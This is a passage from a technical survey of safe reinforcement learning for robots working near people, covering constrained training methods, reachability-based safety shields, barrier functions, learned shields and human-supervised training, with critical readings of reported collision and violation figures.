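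In Wagner and colleagues' method, each update must achieve only a fraction, usually 75%, of the largest cost reduction possible with a small change to the policy, which leaves room to improve the reward. They compared it with ten other methods after 20 million simulated steps, all with a cost budget of zero. On a hard goal-reaching task, CPO completed 86% of episodes without a violation but earned a negative average reward. Their method earned a positive reward, with 68% of episodes free of violations. The safest of the eleven methods reached 88%, so even with a zero budget, every method had violations in at least 12% of episodes. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment. They do not address safety during training because they assume training happens in simulation or a controlled setting.

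A *probabilistic constraint* is less absolute. It requires the robot to stay within a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. A developer can impose this through an ordinary budget, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\Pr[\text{any unsafe step}]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

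A budget of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, without discounting, therefore keeps the chance of an unsafe episode at or below 10%, while a budget of 25 guarantees nothing about that chance. Mestres and colleagues limited unsafe steps because learning tended to stall when they constrained the probability directly, perhaps because a single safe-or-unsafe signal at the end of an episode gives the robot little to learn from. Their target for the humanoid was $\delta=0.1$ with ten-second episodes. If a violation meant hitting somebody, that target would permit about one episode with a collision every 100 seconds.

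Neither approach distinguishes a brief safety violation from a long one. Eckel and colleagues propose a measure that does, the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes, then average these values over one part of training. In their experiments, they average only the worst 10% of batches. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.83 in the first third of training on one task, which means that in those bad batches, the worst episode was unsafe without a break for 83% of its length on average.

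On one of Eckel and colleagues' tasks, CPO and a method called WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. The true gap is probably larger, because each CPO batch held ten episodes and each WCSAC batch only one, and the worst of ten episodes tends to be worse than a single one. This difference in batch size also makes some of their other comparisons hard to trust, because a method with larger batches can look more dangerous than it is.

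A policy with a low EMCC can still be unsafe. TRPO-Lagrangian had some of the lowest values because it learned a short route straight through the forbidden zone, but its cost was about 9, above the limit of 5. EMCC also ignores force, as does a plain count of unsafe steps.

### Limits for crowds and shared tables

A developer who wants a robot to avoid people still has to decide what to penalize. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SoNIC*, found that collisions make a poor training signal, since the penalty comes only at the end of an episode and the robot may not be able to tell which earlier movement caused the collision. They instead penalized the robot for entering a buffer zone around each pedestrian, in proportion to how far it intruded.

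The buffer covers 25 cm around each person's current position, plus an adjustable margin around their next two predicted positions. The margin grows when a prediction misses by more than the current margin, and shrinks by a ninth as much when it doesn't. At one typical setting, it grows by 9 cm or shrinks by 1 cm. These changes balance out when about one prediction in ten falls outside the margin, so the margin is wide for someone who moves erratically and narrow for someone who stands still.

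Yao and colleagues trained their policies in a simulated 12 by 12 m square with 20 pedestrians who did not react to the robot. They then tested the policies in similar crowds, and in crowds where a fifth of the pedestrians could move at up to 2 m/s, a third faster than any pedestrian in training. CrowdNav++ is the earlier method they aimed to improve on. The other four policies all received the estimates of prediction error.

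| Training method | Collisions, familiar crowd | Collisions, some people rushing |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 13.20% | 28.08% |
| Reward only | 5.92% | 23.04% |
| Reward with a fixed penalty for intrusions | 5.09% | 19.47% |
| Budget for collisions | 5.71% | 17.31% |
| Budget for intrusions (SoNIC) | 2.93% | 12.75% |

Most of the headline drop in collisions, from 13.20% to 2.93%, was achieved without the constraint. The fairest test compares the constraint with a fixed penalty for the same intrusions, and there the constraint reduced collisions from 5.09% to 2.93%. The policy with a 3% collision budget had nearly twice that rate in the tests. SoNIC's caution also made it slower, with an average journey of 17.5 seconds compared with 14.1 for CrowdNav++. Yao and colleagues later ran the finished policy on a small wheeled robot among people on an outdoor terrace, where it gave way and reached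 its goals, but they published no collision count for those runs.

In simulated tests, the robot arm trained by Lee and colleagues collided more often with faster obstacles. They trained it in simulation with a method called P3O, which adds a penalty to the training objective when a cost exceeds its budget. Hazra and colleagues criticise P3O for acting only after a violation, and propose a small bonus for staying below the limit that turns smoothly into a penalty above it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, an obstacle moved towards the middle of the arm's path. The arm collided in none of 50 trials when the obstacle stood still, in 6% when it moved at 0.2 m/s, and in 36% at 0.4 m/s. Safety engineers assume that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, four times the higher test speed, and someone reaching across a table can easily move faster than 0.4 m/s. Even at 0.4 m/s, the obstacle was hard to avoid,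 since a conventional controller that knew its exact position and shape still hit it in 18% of trials.

Some tasks require touching a person. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick small objects from a person's open palm while pressing on the hand with no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. The reward included a bonus for a gentle touch and a penalty for force above 50 newtons. They compared the result with CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, and tested the trained policies in 1,000 simulated episodes.

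| Method | Success | Mean force on the hand | Safety violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 9.90 N | 0.20% |
| CPO | 33.33% | 6.09 N | 2.41% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 14.77 N | 0.20% |

CPO had the lowest average force but by far the highest violation rate. Its forces had a standard deviation of 44 newtons, so it must have combined many light touches with a few hard blows, which the average hides. The violation rates are rough. Mulkana and colleagues also list 1, 7 and 1 violations for the three methods, and those counts do not match the percentages for 1,000 episodes.

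ContactRL's success is evidence that safety doesn't have to be a constraint, but its designers adjusted the reward by hand. With a reward only for reaching the object, the arm pressed too hard in 52% of episodes. Adding a term for force reduced this to 13%, and adding terms for smoothness and for slowing down near the hand reduced it to 0.2%. Setting a safety budget as a constraint should spare the developer this search for reward weights.

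All these figures come from policies that had finished training. When Mulkana and colleagues put random variation back into the trained policy's actions, they found that the policy could not guarantee safety by itself. A robot's actions vary in this way the whole time it is exploring. For 360 real handovers with 12 people, the researchers added a shield that capped the arm's kinetic energy. Forces stayed below 10 newtons, but that result is for the shield and the policy together.

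### Can the limit hold from the first update?

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning usually object that the robot can do harm during training, even though the final policy is meant to be safe. Mestres and colleagues answer this most directly with *robust safe gradient flow*, a method that limits violations throughout training if the first policy is safe.

Write $\theta$ for the weights of the policy network and $V(\theta)=J_C-d$ for its excess cost, which is negative while the policy is within budget. At each update, the method starts from the change in weights that ordinary training would make. It then finds the closest change $\xi$ that satisfies

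$$\alpha V(\theta)+\nabla V(\theta)^{\top}\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2\le 0.$$

The middle term is the predicted rise in cost. Without the last term, the condition limits this rise to a fixed share of the room left in the budget. With the settings for Mestres and colleagues' drone, one update can use up at most 1.5% of that room. If a policy is exactly at the limit, its predicted cost must not rise, and if it is over the limit, its predicted cost must fall. The last term penalises large changes, for which the prediction is less reliable.

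With exact values of $V$ and its slope, and small enough training steps, a policy that started within budget would never exceed it. But the training program has to estimate both from trial episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, any excess stays below a margin made up of the estimates' systematic error and a sampling error that shrinks as the number of episodes grows. A developer who knows the margin can lower the budget by the same amount. The guarantee applies to the policy with its exploratory noise, which matters because other methods cause much of their harm during exploration. But it only limits an average, so it doesn't rule out a rare severe accident.

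The proof requires a great deal of data. The number of episodes needed for each update grows with the number of weights in the network, and the squatting humanoid's network has more than 160,000. If no component of the estimated slope exceeds 1, the developer accepts a sampling error of 0.1, and the guarantee should hold with 90% confidence over the roughly 6,000 updates of that training run, the formula requires about 800 million episodes before every update. The whole run used only about 590 million individual steps.

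Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments met neither this condition nor the one on step size, that they have no tight figures for the systematic error, and that the guarantees are loose. One example is the link between budget and probability, which weakens as episodes get longer because they discounted future costs by 1% per step. For a humanoid episode of 500 steps, their formula gives an upper limit of about 3 on the probability of an unsafe episode, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

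The method's experimental results are stronger than its theory. On the squatting task, it had fewer violations and higher rewards than CPO, and fewer violations than a Lagrangian method, which earned similar rewards. The drone learned to avoid moving obstacles with a low violation rate throughout training. But the humanoid and the drone learned entirely in simulation, with thousands of copies running at once, and the physical robots only ran the finished policies. The violations during training were therefore simulated falls and crashes, and the experiments don't test whether the method would protect a person beside a robot that is still learning.

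To stay within a safety limit throughout learning, the robot would first need a safe policy, and a network with random weights is unlikely to provide one. An arm could start with a policy that barely moves it and make larger movements as it learns. A humanoid can't, because even standing still takes skill. Training in simulation is a more realistic way to get a safe starting policy, and it is roughly how Hu and colleagues prepared their whiteboard-wiping robot before it learned on the hardware. The sim-to-real gap then weakens the safety guarantee, since a policy that stays within the limit in simulation may exceed it on the real robot.

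A developer would have to check this on the real robot, which is slow. To be 95% confident that fewer than one episode in 1,000 contains a violation, they would need about 3,000 violation-free episodes in a row. At 20 seconds each, with no time for resets, that takes nearly 17 hours before the first update. If the test uses a dummy in place of a person, it also doesn't show how the policy will cope with someone who moves differently.

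## Can a separate checker block every dangerous movement?

A shield sits between the policy and the motors and lets a movement through only if the robot could still stop in time, whatever the person nearby does next. Because it doesn't depend on what the policy has learned, it can protect people from the robot's first random command. Thumm and Althoff built one of the first shields of this kind for a learning robot arm and tested it on the simulated worktable described earlier.

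### Checking a movement before making it

The policy in their simulation issues a command every fifth of a second, and a planner turns it into an *intended trajectory*, a full schedule of joint positions and speeds. The shield works on a much shorter timescale. Every 4 milliseconds, it checks the next 4-millisecond step:

1. It takes the next step of the intended trajectory and appends a *failsafe trajectory*, which begins where the step ends and brakes the arm to a complete stop along the path it was already following.
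2. It calculates the robot's *reachable set*, all the space the arm could occupy during the step and the braking. It represents each part of the arm by a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) large enough to contain that part's whole movement.
3. It calculates the person's reachable set for the same period, which is everywhere that each part of their body could get to without exceeding an assumed top speed.
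4. If no robot capsule touches a human capsule before the arm comes to rest, the robot executes the step. Otherwise, it brakes along the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

For a hand, the reachable set after a time $t$ is roughly a ball of radius

$$r(t)=r_0+\delta+v_{\max}\,(t+t_d),$$

where $r_0$ is the size of the hand, $\delta$ is the largest error the sensors can make, $t_d$ is their delay and $v_{\max}$ is the assumed top speed, here 2 m/s. The arm's joints turn at up to 2 radians per second. With the braking limits in the simulation, a stop from full speed takes about 0.225 seconds. A hand can travel about 46 cm during that time and the 4-millisecond step before it, so its reachable set extends 46 cm beyond the hand itself. A slower arm stops sooner and can therefore work closer to people.

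Frequent checks make this practical. If the shield checked only once per command, it would have to account for the full fifth of a second plus the braking time, and the hand's reachable set would extend 85 cm. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) give this reason for checking repeatedly during each command in *Human-Robot Gym*, a collection of simulated tasks for robots working with people. They found that 25 checks per command worked about as well as 50. Each check takes about half a millisecond on a laptop.

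### Why the arm can always stop

The guarantee rests on a proof by induction. The proof shows that the robot starts with a failsafe trajectory that has already passed the check, and that if it has one before a step, it also has one after. The robot therefore always has a checked failsafe trajectory.

At the start, the robot has a checked way to stop because the arm is at rest, and staying still counts as a failsafe trajectory. Suppose it also has one at some later step. If the new plan passes the check, the robot executes the step, and the braking part of the new plan becomes its checked way to stop. If the new plan fails, the robot brakes along the old one. The old check still holds because it covered every movement the person could make until the arm came to rest. Either way, the robot still has a checked way to stop, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

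After an override, the shield keeps checking new plans while the arm slows down. The arm resumes work as soon as a plan passes, so it may not come to a full stop.

The proof makes no assumptions about the policy, so it covers both the random commands at the start of training and whatever the network does after its thousandth update. A developer can therefore retrain the robot without repeating the proof. A shielded arm only has to start at rest, whereas constrained training could keep a robot within its limits from the beginning only if someone supplied a safe initial policy.

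### Replacing, projecting and masking

Braking is one of several things a shield can do with an unsafe action. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses a common classification with three types. Suppose the policy outputs a 0.4-radian turn of the robot's elbow towards somebody's hand, and only the first 0.1 radians are safe. *Replacement* substitutes a different action, such as braking or a random movement that passes the check. *Projection* uses the closest safe action, a turn of 0.1 radians. *Masking* removes the unsafe actions beforehand, so the policy can only choose turns of up to 0.1 radians.

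Masking is simplest when the robot chooses from a short list of actions, such as a car deciding whether to change lanes. It is harder for a robot with six joints that can each turn by any amount, because the safe region has a complicated shape that changes as the person moves. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem before every action. Thumm and Althoff object that one well-known projection method is only correct if the solver finds an exact solution in time. Their own shield replaces an unsafe movement with a braking movement it has already calculated.

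*Control barrier functions* are a popular way to do projection. The developer defines a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit, such as the distance between arm and person minus a margin. The checker then finds the command closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\kappa h.$$

With $\kappa$ set to 2 per second, the arm may close a 50 cm gap at up to 1 m/s, but a 10 cm gap at only 20 cm/s, so it slows smoothly as it approaches. Mestres and colleagues' training method applied the same kind of condition to changes in the network's weights instead of the robot's movements. The weakness of a barrier function is that $h$ also changes when the person moves, so the checker needs to know or bound the person's speed. If the person approaches fast enough, the motors may be too weak to satisfy the condition.

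ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", changes what the policy's commands mean, which makes it closer to masking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, extended it to robots that work near people. In the simplest version, let $g$ be the distance in metres that the arm can still move before it reaches its limit, and tie it to an artificial variable $\mu$ by the rule $g=\tfrac12\mu^2$. The pairs $(g,\mu)$ that obey the rule form a curve, the constraint manifold, and $g$ is never negative anywhere on it. ATACOM allows only movements along the curve. If the policy asks for the gap to change at speed $\alpha$, the gap actually changes at

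$$\dot g=\frac{2g}{1+2g}\,\alpha.$$

The checker allows the robot half its commanded speed at 50 cm from the limit, 9% at 5 cm and none at the limit. A second term moves the robot away from an approaching person. Liu and colleagues replaced the speed curve with one that leaves commands almost unchanged until the robot gets close to the limit.

A simulated robot used ATACOM while learning to carry a cup of water past a person whose movements came from a recording. It collided with something about 9 times on average in 2 million training steps, with a standard deviation of about 8. That is a very low rate, but a reachability shield is supposed to allow no dangerous collisions. The difference probably comes from what each method assumes about the person. ATACOM works with the person's current velocity, while a reachable set covers every velocity up to the maximum. ATACOM also measured the distance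 to the person with a neural network, whose estimates can be wrong.

Liu and colleagues then ran the finished policy on a real robot while a person looked at a phone and reached for things on the table. In 25 trials the robot never hit the person, and in 96% of them it delivered the cup, which held sugar instead of water, without a spill. With so few trials, the true collision rate could be as high as about 11%. The robot didn't learn during these trials. Liu and colleagues consider learning from scratch on real hardware impractical, partly because of the time and resets it requires.

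### What shielded robots learned

Thumm and Althoff trained the same learner with and without their shield for 6,000 episodes on each of two tasks. The targets were random in the first task, and the person stood on the shortest path to the target in the second.

| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets: dangerous collisions | About 20% of episodes | None |
| Random targets: success at the end | About 65% | About 65% |
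| Person in the way: dangerous collisions | Nearly every episode at first, about 25% later | None |
| Person in the way: result | Never learned to go round the person | Learned to go round the person |

In the first task, the shield prevented all roughly 1,200 dangerous collisions. It did not reduce final success, but the arm learned slightly faster without it. About a quarter of the shielded arm's episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the target.

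In the second task, the shield also helped the arm learn. A collision ended the episode, so the unprotected arm rarely explored the space beyond the person. The shielded arm stopped before colliding and could try another route in the rest of its 20 seconds.

The training program recorded the action the policy had proposed and what happened next. The shield was therefore part of the environment for the learner, like the limit on how far a joint can turn. A policy trained this way may come to depend on the shield, which is a problem if someone later removes it.

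About 10% of the shielded episodes in the first task ended with the recorded person walking into the stopped arm. Thumm and Althoff count these separately because the shield can't control the person and guarantees only that the arm is at rest before anyone touches it. The distinction is reasonable, but a stopped arm can still hurt someone if it is at face height or holding a screwdriver, so "none" in the table doesn't rule out injuries.

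Overrides also have drawbacks. Sudden braking can be unpleasant for people and hard on the robot, and the arm then needs time to start moving again. In a similar simulated reaching task, Thumm and colleagues (2023) found that the shield intervened in 2.5% of steps on average, or about ten times per 400-step episode, and in up to 7.5% of steps early in training.

Before the robot starts a command, a second check looks further ahead than the ordinary shield, covering the whole command and the braking after it. If the command fails, the program either tries random alternatives until one passes or projects the command onto a nearby safe one. Both versions reduced overrides to about 0.25% of steps, or one per episode. The random alternatives didn't reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. The ordinary shield also kept running, so safety didn't depend on the second check.

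A penalty for triggering the shield worked much less well. In one simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 per override made no difference, while a penalty of 0.1 taught the robot to avoid overrides even when that meant doing its task badly.

Thumm and colleagues also tried PID-Lagrangian, the constrained learning method with a steadier penalty, and assigned a cost of 1 to each override. On the human-robot task, the method didn't find a policy that both did the job well and triggered fewer overrides, even after extensive tuning. This is limited evidence against constrained learning because the shield was also protecting this robot, so the experiment compared ways of reducing overrides rather than preventing collisions.

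The trained policies also ran on a real six-jointed arm near a person. Thumm and colleagues report smoother movements and fewer overrides there but give no counts.

*Human-Robot Gym* tested shielded learning on a wider range of simulated tasks. The robots learned to reach for targets and to pick up and place objects. They made some progress at lifting a board with a person and at handing things over, but failed to learn how to take an object from somebody's hand or build a stack with a person. Thumm and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of handling objects and responding to people. The shield may also have contributed, but they didn't train unshielded robots for comparison. Because a full stop would make handovers impossible, the shield instead slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before contact.

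### How much work a shielded arm gets done

The later SARA shield lets the arm touch people as long as it stays within the contact energy limits. Thumm and colleagues designed it to allow more energy when it can rule out clamping, for example because the gap between the arm and the nearest fixed surface is wider than the body part, or because the arm is moving away from that surface.

To measure how much time this saves, they recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as building a tower of blocks and driving in screws. That gave 30 recordings of three minutes each. They then played the recordings to a simulated arm that moved back and forth between two points, and measured how much of its planned path it completed compared with an arm that had no protection. These are the results for a blunt gripper:

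| Rule | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone comes within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop as late as possible, using reachable sets | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The arm was switched off during the recordings, so nobody had a reason to avoid it. But when Thumm and colleagues ran two of these rules on a real arm with a person working beside it, the results were similar to those from the recordings, at 93.7% for the SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping as late as possible.

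In all these tests, the arm followed a fixed movement and wasn't learning. A learner that chooses its movements at random may head towards people more often, and it would lose time and useful experience with each override. The 92.6% is good evidence that a robot that has finished learning can work efficiently under the shield, but it doesn't show how much the shield would slow learning.

Thumm and colleagues also tested the guarantee with physical measurements. They had the arm press against a certified measuring device that imitated five body parts, using four gripper shapes and repeating each combination five times. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its force limit. To test free contacts, they had the arm hit a pendulum 145 times and calculated the energy of each blow from how high the pendulum swung. Every result was within the limit.

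In the force tests, the researchers entered the position of the "body part" by hand and made sure that the shield treated the contact as clamping. The tests therefore show that the arm moves gently enough when the shield has the right information, but not whether the shield would get that information from sensors in a busy room.

### Where the proof could fail

"Provably safe" means that the robot is safe if the proof's assumptions hold. Some of these assumptions are easier to satisfy in a laboratory than in a workshop or a home.

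The first assumption is that the robot can locate every part of the person with a known maximum error. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-capture system, which tracks people with cameras around the room. They suggest that laser scanners or depth cameras could do the same job, but good average accuracy wouldn't be enough, because a single large error can put a hand outside its calculated reachable set. Losing sight of a hand for half a second is less of a problem, because the shield can enlarge the reachable set by another metre, and the arm will probably stop. It is more dangerous if the system never detects a person, because the shield then doesn't calculate a reachable set for them.

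One obstacle can also block the robot's view of another. In the 2023 navigation experiments, Thumm and colleagues gave the shield the exact position of every obstacle, because accounting for hidden ones would have made it more restrictive. The policy received only simulated laser measurements of the obstacles.

The second assumption is a limit on how fast people move. The limit is 2 m/s for the first shield and 1.6 m/s for the SARA shield, and both figures come from the same safety standard. Someone who trips or snatches a hand away can move faster than either limit. At 3 m/s, a hand travels 69 cm in the time the first shield needs to stop the arm, 23 cm further than the shield allows for. A developer could assume a higher speed, but the arm would then stop more often.

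The third assumption is that the arm brakes as planned. Thumm and Althoff's original proof required the arm to follow its trajectory exactly. The SARA shield allows for a limited error, which engineers have to measure. Learning makes this harder because the robot may start to pick up heavier objects, which may make the arm take longer to stop. Engineers would have to test the braking with the heaviest load the robot can lift, or prevent it from lifting anything heavier than they have tested.

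The clamping check also needs a map of every fixed surface that could trap someone. If the robot learns to push a heavy toolbox against a wall, it creates a surface that isn't on the map. The arm's capsules also don't cover objects that leave its grip, so a shield that checks only the arm would allow an exploring robot to open its gripper mid-swing and throw what it was holding.

The proof still has value because each assumption is about the robot, its sensors or human movement, and engineers can test it separately without knowing anything about the policy.

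### When stopping is dangerous

For the induction argument to hold, every failsafe trajectory must also end in a state where the robot can safely stay for as long as necessary. For an arm bolted to a table, that state is a full stop.

Even robots that can't fall over may not be safe when they stop. In one of the 2023 navigation tasks, the robot had to press the right button among several, but that button could become a wrong one while the robot was touching it. Standing still then broke the rule, so Thumm and colleagues left the buttons out of the shield. PID-Lagrangian, a constrained learning method, greatly reduced the number of wrong presses, which suggests that such methods are useful for less serious limits that a shield can't easily enforce.

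A shield that permits contact has a similar problem. If the arm stops while pressing on a trapped hand, it may keep pressing. In the force tests, an extra sensor on the arm's gripper detected contact and triggered a reaction within a tenth of a second to limit the pressure.

The problem is much worse for a robot that balances. If a two-legged robot freezes its joints mid-stride, its body keeps moving forward and it falls, possibly onto the person the shield was meant to protect. Its failsafe trajectory would have to end in a posture it can hold, such as standing on both feet or sitting down. But standing still requires working motors and sensors, and a push from someone nearby can make the robot lose its balance.

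Sitting down is more stable but takes time. If it took two seconds, a person moving at 1.6 m/s could cover 3.2 m before the robot was safe. A shield built like the arm's would make the robot start to sit whenever anybody came within about three metres, which would rule out most work with people.

Engineers can replace the full stop with a *control invariant set*, a group of states that a suitable controller can keep the robot in indefinitely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The pole falls unless the cart keeps adjusting its position, so the safe states are those close to balance, where a simple backup controller can keep the pole up. The shield lets the policy act only if the backup controller could return the cart and pole to those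 states afterwards.

Invariant sets are hard to calculate for complicated robots. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the most general methods require computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A cart and pole have four variables, two positions and two speeds. If each can take ten values, a computer has to consider 10,000 combinations. A humanoid with 20 joints has at least 40 variables, which gives $10^{40}$ combinations. Faster methods exist for simple controllers, and Goodall and Belardinelli use one, but a simple controller may not be enough to keep a humanoid upright in a crowded room. Thumm and colleagues leave humanoids to future work.

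### Can a shield learn what is dangerous?

All the shields for robot arms above depend on a model written in advance. Several researchers have tried to build shields when no such model exists, by learning from data and accepting a probabilistic guarantee.

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield learns how the robot responds to commands with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. At every step, it estimates the chance that the policy's action followed by the backup controller would lead to an unsafe state or fail to bring the robot back to its invariant set. If the chance is above a small tolerance $\varepsilon_t$, the backup controller takes over. Over a run of $T$ steps, the total risk is then at most the sum of the tolerances:

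$$\Pr[\text{any unsafe state}]\ \le\ \sum_{t=0}^{T}\varepsilon_t.$$

This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost, but the risk allowed at each step has to be tiny. An arm that receives five commands a second receives 144,000 in an eight-hour day. Keeping the risk for the whole day below 1% means limiting the risk at each step to about 7 in 100 million. The model would have to be right about events far rarer than anything in its training data. Goodall and Belardinelli also assume that the backup controller and its invariant set are already available, but for a humanoid, providing them is the hardest part of the problem.

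The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with errors in the data. It uses recorded experience to estimate a range for the probability of each possible outcome of an action, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence. It then allows only behaviour that would stay within the safety limit even if every probability had the worst value in its range. A shield that relies on single best estimates instead can break the limit.

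The result is a guarantee with two levels of uncertainty, such as 99% confidence that the chance of a violation is below 1%. A developer can collect the data from earlier runs, which may have been dangerous themselves, or from a simulator, which brings back the sim-to-real gap. People may also change their behaviour as they get used to a robot, for example by walking closer to it, and the true probabilities may then move outside the ranges.

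*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) requires the least prior knowledge but gives the weakest guarantee, because it limits only the average cost. Its shield relies on a cost critic, a network that many constrained methods use to predict future cost. If the policy's choice would exceed the robot's budget for expected cost, the shield switches to the safest action it has found, just often enough to bring the average back within the budget. In the paper's example, a risky action has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.5, so the robot may take the risky action half the time. If that cost stood for a collision with a person, the shield would permit a collision in half of all attempts.

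The guarantee also depends on how accurate the critic is. If its largest error is $\Delta$ and future costs count for less by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20, twice the budget in most of the experiments. The method did much better in practice. On six simulated tasks without people, its average cost mostly stayed within the budget even early in training, with some excess on the two tasks where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding danger zones. Most of the competing methods exceeded the budget more often. But a critic's predictions are likely to be least reliable at the start of training, when the robot's actions are also most random. For an arm working next to people, a learned shield of this kind is better suited to limiting wear or energy use,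 with a reachability shield underneath to prevent dangerous contact.

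## What do human supervision and resets prevent, and at what cost?

A shield can check only for dangers that its designers have modelled. A person watching the robot may notice others, such as a cup of hot coffee in its gripper or a child who has wandered in, so researchers who train physical robots often keep somebody at the controls. That person may stop movements that could hurt someone, correct movements that are harmless but useless, and put the robot and its objects back for the next attempt. Researchers often count stops and corrections together as human interventions, so a low count may mean that the robot was rarely dangerous, or only that it was rarely stuck.

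### How a robot learns from corrections

Much of the current work builds on HIL-SERL, a training system that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They used it to teach robot arms to plug memory cards into a computer, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt. Training goes as follows:

1. The operator steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in every direction, and records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A program learns from these to recognise success, and it later supplies the reward.
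2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into a demonstration store.
3. The robot starts trying the task. The operator can take over at any moment, and the arm then follows the hand controller instead of the policy.
4. The program saves the operator's corrections in the demonstration store and in a second store of the robot's own experience. The policy's actions go only into the second store.
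5. While the robot works, another process draws equal numbers of examples from the two stores, updates the policy and regularly sends the robot a new version.

The update is *off-policy*, which means that it can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose. The program estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and moves each estimate towards

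$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that followed and $a'$ is what the current policy would do there. It makes no difference to this formula whether the policy or a person chose $a$. If success earns 1 point and $\gamma$ is 0.97, a state 100 steps from success is worth about 0.05 and a state 20 steps away about 0.54. An operator who moves the arm from the first state to the second gives it experience that it might have needed hours to find.

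Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt task took six. The finished policies succeeded in every test, while policies trained only to imitate a similar amount of human data succeeded about half the time.

These interventions mainly speed up learning and don't guarantee safety. The reward records whether the task succeeded, so the program stores the same kind of record whether the operator took over to protect someone's fingers or because the arm was stuck. For safety during contact, Luo and colleagues relied on the arm's low-level controller, which makes the arm yield like a spring and limits the commands it receives. They used no live corrections in one of the fastest tasks, using a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower, because corrections would have been impractical.

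Too much help can also distort what the robot learns. Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that end in success, because the robot then overestimates how well it was doing before the operator stepped in.

### What operators spend their time correcting

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found three main situations in which people had to step in during HIL-SERL training. The arm hovered around one spot because the policy had settled on a poor solution, it kept moving away from the target because the program had wrongly evaluated its actions, or it was exploring normally but was about to hit or catch on an obstacle. It could also jam against the object it was working on. Of these, the risk of hitting or catching on an obstacle is the most relevant to safety.

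AutoSERL replaces the operator's corrections with rules based on a single demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the demonstrated path, the program usually guides it back. If the robot arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. AutoSERL needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks, and at most half as much on two of those. But the demonstrated path avoids only the obstacles that were there during the demonstration. If a colleague later rests an arm across the path, these rules could steer the gripper into the colleague's arm.

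Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained another network to notice when the robot has stopped making progress. It estimates a value $V_t$, which rises towards 1 as the robot nears success, and adds up recent shortfalls:

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i}\big].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the expected progress per step, $\Delta V$ is the actual progress, $K$ is the number of recent steps counted, and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. When $R_t$ gets high enough, a recovery policy steers the arm towards a promising state from an earlier attempt. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.02. An arm stuck at $V=0.3$ for five steps gets a score of about 0.07, ignoring the discount. An arm that gains 0.02 at every step gets a score of zero, even if it hits a person's hand along the way.

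On five real tasks, including inserting a memory card and folding a towel, the operator controlled the arm for 14.6% of training steps with Deng and colleagues' method, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL. Average success was 88%, compared with 81%. Deng and colleagues report this seven-point difference as a relative improvement of 8.6%. With only 20 test episodes per task, the gain in success could easily be due to chance, but the operator's share of control was lower on all five tasks. Deng and colleagues conclude that the main drawback of supervised training is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure, though they still want people on hand for rare unsafe failures.

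A robot needs less correction if it starts from a reasonable policy. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) began with a policy that imitated 20 demonstrations, froze it, and trained a second network to add small adjustments. These start at zero, so the arm doesn't begin by moving at random. The operators followed an explicit rule to take over when a movement was likely to cause failure, damage or a state the robot couldn't recover from, and to let go once it could recover. After at most 45 minutes of training, the robot succeeded in 88% to 100% of tests on five tasks. HIL-SERL failed completely on two of these tasks, which involved threading a cable around an obstacle, and generally needed a larger share of human control.

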